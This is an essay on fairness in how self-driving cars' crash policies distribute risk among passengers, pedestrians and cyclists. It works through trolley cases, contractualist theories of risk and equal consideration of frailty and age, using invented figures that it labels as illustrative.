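# Fairness to the people put at risk by the decisions of autonomous systems

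## When an autonomous system decides who bears a danger

An autonomous system is a machine that selects and carries out actions within a task without a person directing each one. Most of the writing on fairness in this area concerns self-driving cars. Engineers grade driving automation from level 0, where a person does all the driving, to level 5, where the car never needs a human driver. Brooks attributes this scale to the Society of Automotive Engineers in *Unexpected consequences of self driving cars*. When people say that a self-driving car "decides", they mean that its software uses sensor readings to select one of several manoeuvres the car could carry out. The word implies nothing about whether the car understands what is at stake.

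The main argument for self-driving cars is safety. *Driverless Cars and Human Error* (Defant, 2026) compares them with human drivers in the United States, where 39,254 people died in traffic in 2024. But even a much safer car will sometimes crash. *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars* (Nyholm, 2018) explains that heavy vehicles at high speed cannot always stop in time, and that they move among pedestrians, cyclists, animals and human drivers whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. Handing control to a person at the last moment often doesn't help, because human reactions are too slow. So the software has to respond in some way, and in some crashes its response will determine who is in danger.

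A moral dilemma here is a situation in which somebody must bear a harm or a risk of harm, and protecting one person exposes another. An affected party is anyone whose risk of harm depends on which option the system takes. For a self-driving car, this includes passengers but not a bystander who is equally safe whatever the car does. Risk here means the probability of a harm taken together with its severity, although in ordinary speech it often means probability alone. The two are usually multiplied, which Goodall (2016) illustrates with a nuclear reactor in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*. If a meltdown would kill 10,000 people and has a 0.01 per cent chance of happening, the expected loss is one life.

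People choose the policy, which is the general rule or trained disposition from which a system's individual decisions follow. Goodall notes that programmers may write the relevant logic years before the crash. In a traditional program, they write each step by hand. With machine learning, as Basl and Behrends (2020) explain in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, designers supply examples and mark which outputs are desirable, and a learning algorithm derives a procedure that nobody specified step by step. They compare this to training a dog, since nobody can teach a dog to sit by wiring its brain. A design team can therefore settle how a car behaves in a crash without ever discussing crashes. Even a company that declines to choose a crash policy ships one, because, as Hübner and White (2018) point out in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, the car will react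 somehow, whether its makers planned the reaction or it results from the overall control setup.

The people who approve self-driving cars also help decide who bears the danger. The World Economic Forum's *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* (2018) reports that in September 2016 the US road-safety regulator asked developers to certify that they had taken ethical considerations into account. Also in 2016, Christoph von Hugo of Mercedes told an interviewer at the Paris motor show that his company's self-driving cars would always put their owners first, a policy meant to cover every future crash. He retracted the remark after an outcry, as Nyholm recounts.

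The people who set a car's policy don't know which situations it will meet, and the car will have incomplete information when it meets them. Goodall imagines a car whose software estimates a 90 per cent chance that a pedestrian is on the pavement ahead, a 70 per cent chance that she will run into the road, and a 98 per cent chance that the blind spot is clear. Whether the car should change lanes depends on all three figures and on how bad each possible collision would be.

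### The junction case

The junction case is an invented example that combines these elements. A self-driving car with one passenger is approaching a junction when a pedestrian steps out in front of it. A cyclist is riding alongside. The car can brake in its lane, swerve towards the cyclist, hit a barrier, or spin across the road. The table gives fictitious figures for each person's risk of death under each manoeuvre.

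| Manoeuvre | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Passenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 24% | 0% | 1% |
| Swerve towards the cyclist | 0% | 18% | 2% |
| Hit the barrier | 6% | 6% | 12% |
| Spin across the road | 13% | 13% | 13% |

The harm is always death, so its severity is constant and the percentages can stand for the risks. If the car braked in lane in a hundred such situations, we would expect about 24 pedestrians and one passenger to die. In any single case, the most likely result is that all three people survive, whichever manoeuvre the car performs. People with different ideas of fairness would choose different rows.

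### Whether such cases matter

Examples like this one derive from the trolley problem, which Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone can divert it onto a track where it will kill one. *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) defines the version for cars as a case in which the car has two options with known consequences, and neither satisfies the interests of everyone affected. The junction case also involves conflicting interests, but it has four options, and their consequences are known only as probabilities. Many engineers and quite a few philosophers think such cases are a distraction.

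Their most common reason is that such situations hardly ever arise, and that engineers design the cars to avoid them. Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* reports that David Twohig, a former director at the robotaxi company Waymo, called the dilemma a myth in August 2026, because a self-driving car could not, in theory, end up where it cannot prevent the accident. The French magazine's summary expresses doubt about this. Keeling relates a more careful version from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, in which a car is unlikely to face a dilemma while it can still control the outcome, because the speeds at which dilemmas arise are usually too high for that control.

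Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, argues instead from physics that the car faces no dilemma, because, given what it can know and how tyres grip, braking hard in a straight line is always less risky than swerving. Davnall limits this result to cases with a single vehicle, and it is doubtful whether the junction case qualifies, because it involves a cyclist. Even if it does, and realistic numbers would make braking the least risky option overall, the pedestrian would still bear nearly all of the danger and could ask why that is acceptable. Physics can establish the size of the risks, but the conclusion that no other manoeuvre would be clearly better also requires a moral premise.

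Real crashes give the sceptics some support. *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) reports that the first person to die in a car under automated control, in 2016, was riding in a Tesla whose sensors did not properly distinguish a white truck from the bright sky. The car failed to perceive the truck and did not choose among possible victims. Twohig's stronger claim, that the accident is always preventable, seems much less secure. Defant notes that a Waymo vehicle struck a child in January 2026, and *The False 'Trolley Problem' At the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (Wilson, 2025) reports that the company has said it has a "plan" for when one of its cars kills someone. Neither fact shows that dilemmas occur, but both show that designing a car to avoid accidents does not guarantee that they will never happen.

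Wilson also complains that planning for deaths diverts effort from creating a world in which no car kills anyone. Older critics of the trolley problem had a similar objection. Nyholm cites the novelist Dorothy Allison, who refused to say whom a single lifeboat should rescue and asked why nobody had provided more lifeboats. Her question is a good one, but it doesn't settle whom to rescue once people are in the water. In an earlier review, Nyholm used lifeboats to argue for planning. He compared leaving a car without any policy for crashes to leaving the Titanic without lifeboats because the ship was thought unsinkable.

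Keeling sorts the academic objections into four arguments and answers each. According to the Not Going to Happen Argument, trolley cases are irrelevant because cars will not meet them. Keeling thinks that they might, since a bus could swerve into the car's lane on a narrow bridge, so that the car must hit either the bus or the side of the bridge. But he argues that the cases would be relevant even if cars never met them. No gas is ideal, yet the ideal gas law roughly describes how pressure, volume and temperature depend on one another in real gases. Invented cases are useful in ethics in a similar way, because they isolate one property of an act to see whether it makes a moral difference. Suppose that a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. The car can brake and let the crowd die, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing the rider but saving the crowd. If minimising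 harm were all that mattered, the car would have to ram the motorcyclist. Keeling presumes that braking is permissible, and infers that something besides the amount of harm matters, perhaps the difference between doing harm and allowing it. The case will not persuade someone who thinks that ramming is required, but it does make them state that view explicitly.

The Moral Difference Argument points to what trolley cases leave out, such as who caused the danger and, above all, uncertainty. Keeling's reply to the first omission is that no single case has to contain everything; a consideration that matters does not stop mattering because others do too. His reply about uncertainty uses the standard model of choice under risk. The car's software should select the action *a* that gives the highest value of

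Σ cr(ωᵢ) × u(xᵢ)

where each ωᵢ is a way the world might be (the pedestrian steps out, or she does not), cr(ωᵢ) is the degree of belief that the world is that way, xᵢ is the outcome of *a* if it is, and u(xᵢ) is the moral value of that outcome. Uncertainty enters through cr. Trolley cases bear only on u, and someone has to settle u whether or not the outcomes are certain.

This seems right about questions such as whether killing is worse than letting die, but it is less convincing about how risk should be shared. A case with certain outcomes cannot show whether a 13 per cent risk for everybody is fairer than a 24 per cent risk for one person, because nobody in such a case has a 13 per cent risk. Keeling defines outcomes broadly enough that u might include how an action distributed the chances, but the evidence for giving that any weight would have to come from cases that involve chance. Such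 cases are easy to construct. Basl and Behrends observe that a thought experiment can give pulling the switch an 80 per cent chance of diverting the trolley.

Keeling concedes most to the Impossible Deliberation Argument. Some philosophers have written collision algorithms that take a trolley case as input and return the permitted action. These algorithms assume explicit rules, but engineers increasingly rely on neural networks. They also require information about everyone's chances of survival that a car will not have. Keeling calls the objection decisive against this use of trolley cases. He replies that an account of what makes an action right need not also be a procedure for deciding what to do. Engineers can use the account as they design and train the system, even if nothing in the finished software refers to it.

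Basl and Behrends imagine two programmers who both want to save as many lives as possible. One wants half of the training data to consist of accident scenarios. The other replies that this could make the car worse at ordinary driving, and so cause more accidents than it mitigates. If the second programmer is right, the policy that saves the most lives may produce a car that, in a few rare cases, veers into five people and spares one. Taken alone, that decision violates the principle of saving the most lives, but the programmers have still applied the principle correctly, because they chose a policy for every situation the car will meet. A row of the junction table is therefore a poor guide to programming if programmers read it as an instruction for that moment. They have to ask what policy would produce the decision in that row, and what else the same policy would do.

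The last argument, also from Himmelreich, is the Wrong Question Argument. He argues that because people disagree about morality, society should look for a political compromise and leave moral theory aside. Keeling accepts that a policy needs broad public acceptance but denies that acceptance is enough, since a majority might endorse an immoral rule. It is also unclear which policy a tally of preferences would support. Nyholm describes surveys in which people wanted other people's cars to minimise total harm but their own car to protect them, and no single policy for everyone can satisfy both wishes.

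### Risk in ordinary driving

The problem would remain even if no car ever met a dilemma as sharp as the junction case. Goodall points out that a car's position in its lane, the gap it leaves around a pedestrian and its distance from the vehicle in front all carry some risk of a crash. Keeling's examples of everyday dilemmas include how hard to brake before a crossing when somebody may step out. Human drivers settle these things by habit, but software makes the same choices across a whole fleet, so a small imbalance in risk becomes a real difference in who gets hurt.

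Goodall takes an example from a patent in which a self-driving car in the middle lane of a motorway has a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. To reduce the expected harm, the self-driving car moves slightly away from the truck and towards the small car. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes than drivers of small cars. The policy moves risk from one group to another without anyone's consent, which Goodall thinks may be legal but seems unfair.

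A second patent, from Google, shows how value judgements enter the software's calculations. A car is waiting behind a truck that hides the traffic light, and the software has to weigh a better view against the dangers of changing lanes. Each bad event has a magnitude, which the software multiplies by the event's probability to get a penalty. Hitting a pedestrian has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001 per cent, so its penalty is 1. Losing the car's present view has a magnitude of 10 and a probability of 10 per cent, so its penalty is also 1. Goodall warns that these figures are illustrative, but somebody has to choose figures for any working system of this type. He favours the method partly because investigators can inspect the numbers after a crash and argue about them.

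The method does not settle whether it is enough for a decision to reduce total harm, or whether the decision must also be fair to each person it endangers. The driver of the small car, the pedestrian or the cyclist at the junction could accept every figure in the calculation and still object to the result because it raised their own risk.

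## Why a decision must be justifiable to each person affected

In the junction case, the total danger is lowest if the car swerves towards the cyclist. The three risks in that row add up to 20 per cent, against 24 for hitting the barrier, 25 for braking and 39 for spinning. Engineers who wanted as few deaths as possible would therefore choose a policy under which the car swerves, and the cyclist, who would be safe if the car braked, would have an 18 per cent chance of dying. That gives the cyclist a complaint, meaning an objection that a person can raise on his or her own behalf. The argument that somebody owes the cyclist an answer, and that the answer has to be about fairness, has three premises and a conclusion:

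1. An autonomous system imposes risks on people who did not choose them.
2. Whoever imposes a risk on a person owes that person a justification.
3. The fact that other people gain more does not by itself answer the person's complaint.
4. The justification must therefore show that the policy treats the person fairly.

### Testing the premises

People chose the risk only in part. The passenger chose to get into the car, and the pedestrian chose to step out. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, add that people who use cars put others at risk however carefully they drive, so riders help to create the danger as well as bearing some of it. But these people did not choose the crash policy when they chose to travel. The passenger had no say in whether the car would brake or hit a barrier, and the cyclist had no say in anything the car did. The argument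 requires only that the size of a person's risk depends on a policy somebody else chose. A person's own conduct may weaken their complaint, but that is a question about liability, which arises only if they have a complaint in the first place.

An example from the philosopher James Lenman, used in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen 2019), suggests that people owe each other a justification even for a risk that comes to nothing. Jones puts a bullet in a revolver, spins the chamber, aims at Smith and pulls the trigger. The gun does not fire. Smith is unhurt, but he plainly has a complaint. However, almost everything people do endangers somebody. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) mentions commuters whose brakes might fail and appliances that might short-circuit and start a fire. If people needed the agreement of everyone they endangered, they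 could do hardly anything. So the premise is plausible only if a justification requires less than consent. It requires a reason that takes account of the person's own position and that the person could not reasonably dismiss.

Consequentialists, who judge conduct by how good its results are, think the cyclist already has such a reason. When the engineers added up the risks, they gave the cyclist's death the same weight as the pedestrian's and the passenger's. If the cyclist and the pedestrian changed places, the total would be the same. Choosing a manoeuvre with a higher total risk because the cyclist objects would let one person's death count for more than another's. This is a strong reply. It rules out always putting the car's owner first, for instance, unless doing so would save more lives indirectly.

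Its weakness is clearer in Endörfer's example, in which killing a man called Bob would spare ten million people some slight discomfort. If every discomfort has some weight, enough of them may outweigh a death. Yet none of the ten million has a complaint nearly as serious as Bob's, and telling him that his death was counted in full gives him no reason to accept it. A consequentialist can answer that no amount of discomfort is as bad as a death, but that doesn't settle the disagreement at the junction, where every harm is a death. If the car could only swerve or brake, one could justify swerving to the cyclist, who would face an 18 per cent risk, by pointing out that braking would expose the pedestrian to a 24 per cent risk. But the car could also hit the barrier, and then nobody would face more than 12 per cent. The only reason left to give the cyclist is that swerving makes the total risk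 four percentage points lower than hitting the barrier would, and no single person would bear that total.

The conclusion follows only once other possible answers to the cyclist's complaint have been ruled out. The cyclist might have agreed to the policy, might be liable for the danger, or might be better off under the policy. Any of these could answer the complaint without appealing to fairness. If none applies, the remaining question is whether the cyclist's burden is acceptable compared with the burdens other people would bear instead, which is the question of whether the policy is fair.

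### Contractualism and its difficulty with risk

Contractualism is the view that conduct is permissible when it follows principles that nobody could reasonably reject. T. M. Scanlon gave it its best-known form in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). As Suikkanen explains it, one imagines people adopting different principles for some area of life and asks what objections individuals could make to each. People may object to a principle only because of how it affects them personally. They cannot combine their complaints with other people's, although one person can add together several burdens of their own. The objections must also be generic, meaning that anyone in the same position would have them. Scanlon's examples include bodily injury, losing control over one's own body and being unable to rely on other people's assurances. These objections are then compared using the Greater Burden Principle,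 under which it is unreasonable to reject a principle because it burdens you if every alternative would burden someone else much more.

On this view, Bob's death outweighs any number of discomforts, because it is compared with each person's discomfort separately. The method also suits crash policies, which are general rules. But Bob was certain to die, while the cyclist has an 18 per cent chance of dying. Scanlon's test does not specify whether to treat that risk as a small burden the cyclist is certain to bear or a large one the cyclist will probably escape.

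Ex ante contractualists compare people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. For each person, they multiply every burden that a principle might bring by its probability and add up the results. Ex post contractualists compare the harms that people will foreseeably suffer, without discounting them by their probability. Scanlon defended the ex post version in his book but, as Suikkanen notes, has since endorsed the ex ante one.

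Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, gives an example, which Suikkanen retells, where ex ante and ex post contractualists make different choices. A virus will kill a million children unless they all receive one of two vaccines. The safe vaccine is certain to save every child's life, but the virus will still paralyse one of each child's legs. The risky vaccine gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of escaping unharmed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Ex ante contractualists choose the risky vaccine, because it is in each child's interest to accept a small chance of death to avoid certain paralysis. But about a thousand children will then die, and each of them has a stronger complaint than a child who walks with crutches. So ex post contractualists have to choose the safe vaccine and leave a million children with a paralysed leg, which seems the wrong choice.

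The standard objection to the ex post version is that it forbids too much. Endörfer discusses a case in which debris from aircraft occasionally injures people on the ground. Ten million people who never fly live under the flight paths, and each has a one in a million chance of a severe injury over a lifetime. About ten of them will be severely injured, and each will have a stronger complaint than anyone who would have to do without air travel, so the ex post version forbids flying.

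Endörfer tries to soften the result by limiting it to foreseeable harms. He explains foreseeability both as each of *n* people having a risk of about 1 in *n* and as somebody being nearly certain to suffer the harm. These explanations do not quite agree, because if the risks are independent, a 1 in *n* risk for each person gives only about a 63 per cent chance that anyone suffers the harm. The difference hardly matters for a large fleet of self-driving cars, whose makers can be close to certain that somebody will die. Their best defence is that human drivers kill people too, so somebody would have an equally strong complaint if the cars stayed off the road.

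Critics of the ex ante version worry instead that it permits too much. Suikkanen takes a case from Sophia Reibetanz Moreau, in which a hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains one unexploded mine. Only you can find and remove it, but doing so in bad weather will give you pneumonia. The explosion would be ten times as bad for its victim as pneumonia would be for you. Each labourer has a 1 per cent chance of hitting the mine, so each has a discounted complaint of 10 × 0.01, or a tenth of yours. Ex ante contractualists have to conclude that you may leave the mine where it is, although everyone knows that one labourer will suffer the full injury. Reibetanz Moreau replies that people don't know only who the victim will be, and that this should make no moral difference.

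In Suikkanen's account, Frick answers with the case of Clara, a child who chooses between the two vaccines for herself alone. If she picks the risky one and is unlucky, she has no complaint. Frick sees no reason why an unlucky child among a million should have one merely because another child would have died if this one had not. The answer works well for the vaccines, where the children who might die are the same ones who stand to gain. It seems weaker for the minefield, because the labourers run their risk so that somebody else can avoid pneumonia, while Clara runs hers for her own benefit.

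Scanlon originally rejected the ex ante version for another reason. A rule could allow doctors to pick a few people at random and subject them to dangerous experiments. This rule might improve everyone's prospects beforehand, because each person would probably gain from the medical advances and would probably never be a subject. Frick replies with a "decomposition test", which requires each voluntary act in a multi-stage policy to be justifiable to each person at the time of that act. The rule fails this test when doctors experiment on an unwilling subject.

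James (2012), though one of the main defenders of the ex ante version, raises a different worry in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*. Once people discount every harm by its probability, it is unclear how contractualism differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The two agree in the vaccine case because all the children have the same prospects. Each child's expected loss is a millionth of the total, so whichever vaccine is better for one child is also better in total. Ex ante contractualists can disagree with cost-benefit analysts only when people's prospects differ.

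Suikkanen tries to combine the two versions. He gives full weight to the harms people suffer, as ex post contractualists do, but adds a second complaint about having had to live under a risk. If Jones's gun fires, Smith's death gives him one complaint and the risk Jones imposed gives him another. In the vaccine case, Suikkanen compares Ben, whose leg the virus paralyses under the safe vaccine, with Stephen, who dies under the risky one. Stephen suffers the worse harm, but he lived under only a 1 in 1,000 risk, while Ben faced certain paralysis. If complaints about risk carry enough weight, Ben's two complaints together outweigh Stephen's, and the risky vaccine is the right choice. Suikkanen can also condemn the medical experiments, because the subjects suffer the full harm and lose control over their own bodies, after having lived under the risk of both.

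Ben's paralysis seems to be counted twice, once as a harm and once as a certainty of that same harm. Suikkanen also does not specify how much weight a risk should have. He shows that some weighting will produce the right verdicts in such cases, whatever they are, and he regards this as a strength because it removes the counterexamples. But someone who does not yet know the right verdict cannot find it by applying the theory.

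### Whether minimising casualties is in everyone's interest

If minimising casualties were in each person's interest before any crash, the makers of such a policy could answer the cyclist without mentioning fairness. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin developed this argument to settle whether self-driving cars should be on the roads at all. They were answering the philosopher Patrick Lin, who imagined the cars halving the 32,000 annual road deaths in the United States. The cars might do so by saving 20,000 people while being involved in the deaths of 4,000 others who would otherwise have lived. Lin found something troubling in this trade of lives.

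Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reply that whether a decision is in someone's interest depends on the probabilities at the time it is made. If a well-informed friend advises a traveller going from Egypt to South Africa to fly because flying is safer than taking the boat, the advice is good even if the plane crashes and the boat arrives safely. Similarly, glued-in windscreens make car occupants safer, even though one may some day delay a rescue and cause a death. They concede, however, that it could be a major ethical problem if autonomous cars raised the risks for an identifiable group.

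The argument about how to program crashes probably comes from a German article by the same two philosophers, *Selbstfahrende Autos und Trolley-Probleme* (Hevelke, 2016). The article considers cars that weigh potential victims against each other to minimise the number and severity of injuries, and one of its main themes is the danger of raising the risk for certain groups. A year later, Germany's government-appointed Ethics Commission stated the argument plainly in *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). Nida-Rümelin had spoken to the Commission about dilemmas, and its report cites the article.

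Germany's constitutional court held in 2006 that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, and the Commission had to respect that judgment. The Commission argued that crash programming is different because nobody knows at the time of programming who the victims will be. If the programming reduces every road user's risk "in equal measure", it reasoned, then it was also in the interest of the people the cars later sacrifice. The Commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people nobody can identify beforehand. But it refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, and its members could not agree about cases in which several people are already in imminent danger.

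The refusal is in tension with the argument, since a car that minimises casualties will sometimes save several people by endangering one. The decomposition test helps to explain this tension. Someone who is equally likely to be the pedestrian, the cyclist or the passenger at the junction has a 6.7 per cent risk of death if the car swerves and an 8 per cent risk if it hits the barrier. Beforehand, swerving is the better policy for that person. At the junction, the cyclist has an 18 per cent risk if the car swerves, so swerving is no longer a good bet for the cyclist. Engineers might reply that the test covers only voluntary acts, and that their voluntary act was the programming, which they finished long ago. That reply seems too easy, because someone who built a machine to seize random people for medical experiments could say the same.

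Nyholm describes a similar argument by Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller, who hold that everyone has a selfish reason to want all cars to minimise harm, because this gives each person the best chance of surviving a crash. He objects that people will want to know after a crash whether some moral value directly justified what happened, and that earlier self-interest is not such a value. He also reports Hübner and White's objection that the argument ignores how far different people are involved in risky traffic. This objection threatens the argument even if self-interest could justify the outcome, because people who take part in traffic in different ways have different prospects.

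### Riders and walkers

In a hypothetical city, 900,000 people ride in self-driving cars and 100,000 only walk. Officials can choose between two crash policies. Under policy M, which minimises deaths, the cars protect their riders well and leave walkers with more of the danger. Under policy N, everyone faces the same risk.

| Policy | Rider's yearly risk of death | Walker's yearly risk of death | Riders killed per year | Walkers killed per year | All deaths |
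|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.8 in 100,000 | 2.8 in 100,000 | 7.2 | 2.8 | 10 |
| N | 1.1 in 100,000 | 1.1 in 100,000 | 9.9 | 1.1 | 11 |

One fewer person dies each year under M than under N, but M is not in everyone's interest, because a walker is more than twice as likely to die under M. Nobody knows which walkers the cars will kill, but walkers know they are in the group that M puts at greater risk, which is enough for them to prefer N.

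The officials might ask the walkers to forget for a moment that they are walkers. A person who did not know whether he or she was a rider or a walker would have a 90 per cent chance of being a rider. That person's risk would be 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 2.8, or 1.0 in 100,000, under M and 1.1 under N, so M would be the better choice. The calculation is correct, but it gives the walkers no reason to accept M, because it only presents the city's average death rate as one person's prospects. The children in the vaccine case really do not know who will be unlucky, whereas the walkers would be pretending not to know that they are walkers.

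M can also be defended by comparing it with human driving. Suppose that when people drove the cars, everybody had a yearly risk of 3 in 100,000. Then M lowers the risk for both riders and walkers, and it meets Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's condition because no group is worse off than before. It does not meet the Ethics Commission's stricter condition, because a rider's risk falls by 2.2 in 100,000 and a walker's by only 0.2. The walkers can agree that self-driving cars have made the city safer for them and still complain that the officials could have chosen N but didn't. Whether a policy is in someone's interest depends on the alternative, and M is in the walkers' interest compared with human driving but not compared with N.

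The different kinds of contractualist disagree about the case:

- Ex ante contractualists side with the walkers. Each walker loses 1.7 in 100,000 under M, while each rider loses only 0.3 under N, so the walker's complaint is more than five times as large.
- Ex post contractualists find that somebody dies under either policy, and the strongest complaints are equal. Suikkanen reports that Scanlon breaks such ties in favour of the principle to which fewer people have the strongest complaint, which here is M.
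- Suikkanen's own view favours N, because a dead walker under M can complain of death and a risk of 2.8, whereas anyone who dies under N can complain of death and a risk of only 1.1.

Ex ante contractualists need not treat the walkers like the people under the flight paths, though both bear a small risk for the benefit of others. The people under the flight paths bear a tiny risk so that others can have something large and certain, the ability to fly. A rider gains only a slightly smaller chance of death from M, and a walker's chance of death rises by more than a rider's falls. Anyone who thinks a walker's 2.8 in 100,000 is too small to complain about must think the same of a rider's 0.3.

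The walkers' objection holds only if they remain walkers. If everybody in the city rode for nine years out of ten and walked for the tenth, each person's average risk would be lower under M, and the officials could honestly recommend M to all of them. But people who walk because they cannot afford a car ride, or are afraid of one, will not take turns this way.

A harder question is how many deaths the walkers can ask the rest of the city to accept. Riders can object that 2.7 more of them die each year under N, while only 1.7 walkers are saved. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, examines the same conflict in Geoffrey Rose's work between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. John finds that ex ante contractualism fits many intuitions about such cases but perhaps cannot fit them all. Changing the figures shows why. If N gave everyone a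 risk of 1.7 in 100,000, seventeen people would die each year, compared with ten under M, but a walker would still lose more under M (1.1) than a rider would under N (0.9). Ex ante contractualists who compare losses in this way would accept up to eight extra deaths, since the complaints balance when N's risk reaches 1.8. If they instead compared the highest risk that anyone bears under each policy, they would prefer N even at almost 28 deaths a year, because everyone's risk would still be slightly lower than the walkers' risk under M. Few people would accept that many deaths.

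In a similar case, discussed by both Frick and Suikkanen, a miner called Gareth is trapped and will almost certainly die unless the mine's owners spend all their funds on a rescue. They could instead improve safety and reduce the risk of death from 3 per cent to 1 per cent for each of a hundred other miners, saving about two lives. Ex ante contractualists favour Gareth, because his claim to be saved from near-certain death is stronger than any other miner's claim to a reduction of two percentage points in risk. But they would have to favour him even if there were a million other miners and the improvements would save 20,000 lives. Frick concludes that what people owe to Gareth is only one of the things that make an act right, and that 20,000 lives can outweigh it.

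Suikkanen thinks a contractualist can reach that verdict without appealing to anything outside the theory. A principle that required rescue no matter what it took would leave everyone living under serious risks, so each person could object to it. But each miner loses the same two percentage points whether there are a hundred miners or a million, so his argument has to assume that the principle would also endanger people in many other situations. Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) is more critical of Frick. It rejects his argument for giving identified people priority over unidentified ones and argues that contractualists should amend the ex post version instead.

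If Frick is right, greater numbers can outweigh a complaint without answering it. Even if the owners made the correct decision, Gareth would still be right that nobody had justified it to him. The walkers' objection is much stronger than Gareth's against a million miners. In a city of a million people, choosing N would cause one extra death a year and reduce each walker's risk by about 60 per cent, so their objection seems to succeed, and the officials should choose N. With seven extra deaths instead of one, the answer is much less clear, and considering complaints one at a time will not settle it.

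## Equal consideration and the facts about people that may count

To compare the walkers' complaints with the riders', the officials needed to know only the size of each person's risk. But the people at risk also differ in other ways. At the junction, the pedestrian might be eighty and frail, the cyclist might be wearing a helmet, and the passenger might be a surgeon. Whether the car treats them fairly depends partly on which of these facts its policy responds to.

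A common starting point is equal consideration, which means giving the same weight to the similar interests of everyone affected. The philosopher Peter Singer made the principle well known in *Practical Ethics* (1979), where he illustrates it with two earthquake victims, one in agony from a crushed leg and the other in mild pain from a gashed thigh. There are two doses of morphine. Equal treatment would mean one dose each, but the second dose would relieve more pain if it also went to the person with the crushed leg. Someone who cares equally about both people's pain would therefore give both doses to the person with the crushed leg.

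### What "equal" can mean

Suppose a car's brakes have failed and it must hit one of two people. The same impact would kill a fit adult in 10 per cent of cases and a frail one in 40 per cent. The table uses these invented figures to compare four policies.

| What the car does | Fit person's risk of death | Frail person's risk of death | Deaths per 100 such cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 5% | 20% | 25 |
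| Hits the fit person four times in five | 8% | 8% | 16 |
| Always hits the fit person | 10% | 0% | 10 |
| Stays in its lane, where the frail person is standing | 0% | 40% | 40 |

Suppose a self-driving car must hit either a frail person or a fit person, and the frail person is four times as likely to die if hit. If the car chooses at random, both are equally likely to be hit, but the frail person has a higher risk of death. To give them an equal risk of death, the car has to treat them differently and hit the fit person more often. If it always hits the fit person, the two people have neither an equal chance of being hit nor an equal risk of death. This can still give them equal consideration, because the car counts each death the same and bases its choice on how likely each person is to die if hit.

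Equal risk can also conflict with equal consideration. At the junction, spinning across the road gives all three people the same risk of death, but each of them would be safer if the car hit the barrier. Choosing the spin merely because it makes their risks equal would give no weight to their interests.

Ignoring personal traits is different from giving people equal chances. *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025) calls ignoring such traits impartiality. It takes the idea from the philosopher Bernard Gert, who held that a choice is impartial when a certain kind of consideration does not influence it. In the paper's example, a car is heading for a woman and can save her only by swerving into a man. If the car stays on course because that is its rule, the choice is impartial, since neither person's sex influenced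 it. But the woman had no chance of escaping, so she and the man did not have equal chances.

Impartiality therefore rules out some reasons for a choice without settling what the car should do. Paulo and colleagues conclude that the car also needs a decision rule, such as staying on course, choosing at random, alternating, or saving as many people as possible. Sometimes it needs more than one. Suppose that a car will kill a mother and her child if it drives straight, only the child if it swerves left, and only the mother if it swerves right. A rule to save the most lives requires the car to swerve but doesn't determine which way, so the car would also have to choose at random between left and right.

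Equal consideration and strict impartiality conflict in the case of the frail person. To give equal weight to two people's interests, the car has to estimate what an impact would do to each of them, but under strict impartiality it may not use the most important evidence, which is the person's frailty.

### Facts that predict harm and facts that rank people

A fact about a person can enter a car's calculations in two places. It can change the probability that a manoeuvre kills the person, or it can change the value the software assigns to that death. Frailty affects the probability. Social status can affect only the value, since an impact does the same damage to a surgeon as to a homeless person of the same build. Equal consideration permits facts that predict harm but forbids ranking people whose interests are alike. That excludes any ranking by sex, because men and women have the same interest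 in staying alive. (The number of people in danger is not a fact about any one of them and raises separate problems.)

Social worth is harder to exclude, because equal consideration extends to the other people a death affects. If a surgeon dies, her patients may suffer. Paulo and colleagues note that someone might call a preference for doctors over criminals impartial on these grounds, but then somebody has to decide which differences between people are morally relevant. A hospital in an epidemic might reasonably treat its nurses first, because it knows that patients are waiting for their care. Even if a car could recognise a nurse on a crossing, it would have no such information. Across a whole fleet, a policy of favouring people for their social worth would mostly protect those in respected occupations.

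Age is the hardest case because old people are on average more likely to die from the same impact but also have fewer years to lose. Patrick Lin imagines a car that will kill both an eight-year-old girl and an eighty-year-old woman unless it swerves into one of them. The girl might lose seventy-five years and the woman ten. If the number of years lost is what matters, the girl has more at stake and equal consideration favours her. The philosopher John Harris has argued that anyone who wants to go on living stands to lose the same thing, the rest of their life, however long it would have been. On that view, the girl's and the woman's interests are alike. Singer's principle can't be used to choose between these positions, because it applies only once someone has settled which interests are alike.

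Another argument for favouring the young is that everyone who is old was once a child, whereas people do not change sex simply by living longer. A person who lived a full life under a policy that protected children would benefit from it first and be disadvantaged by it later, much as the people in the city could all gain from policy M if they took turns riding and walking. Norman Daniels has used similar reasoning about how to divide medical care between age groups. However, people who are already eighty when self-driving cars arrive would be disadvantaged by the policy without ever having benefited from it, and that would remain partly true of older people for decades.

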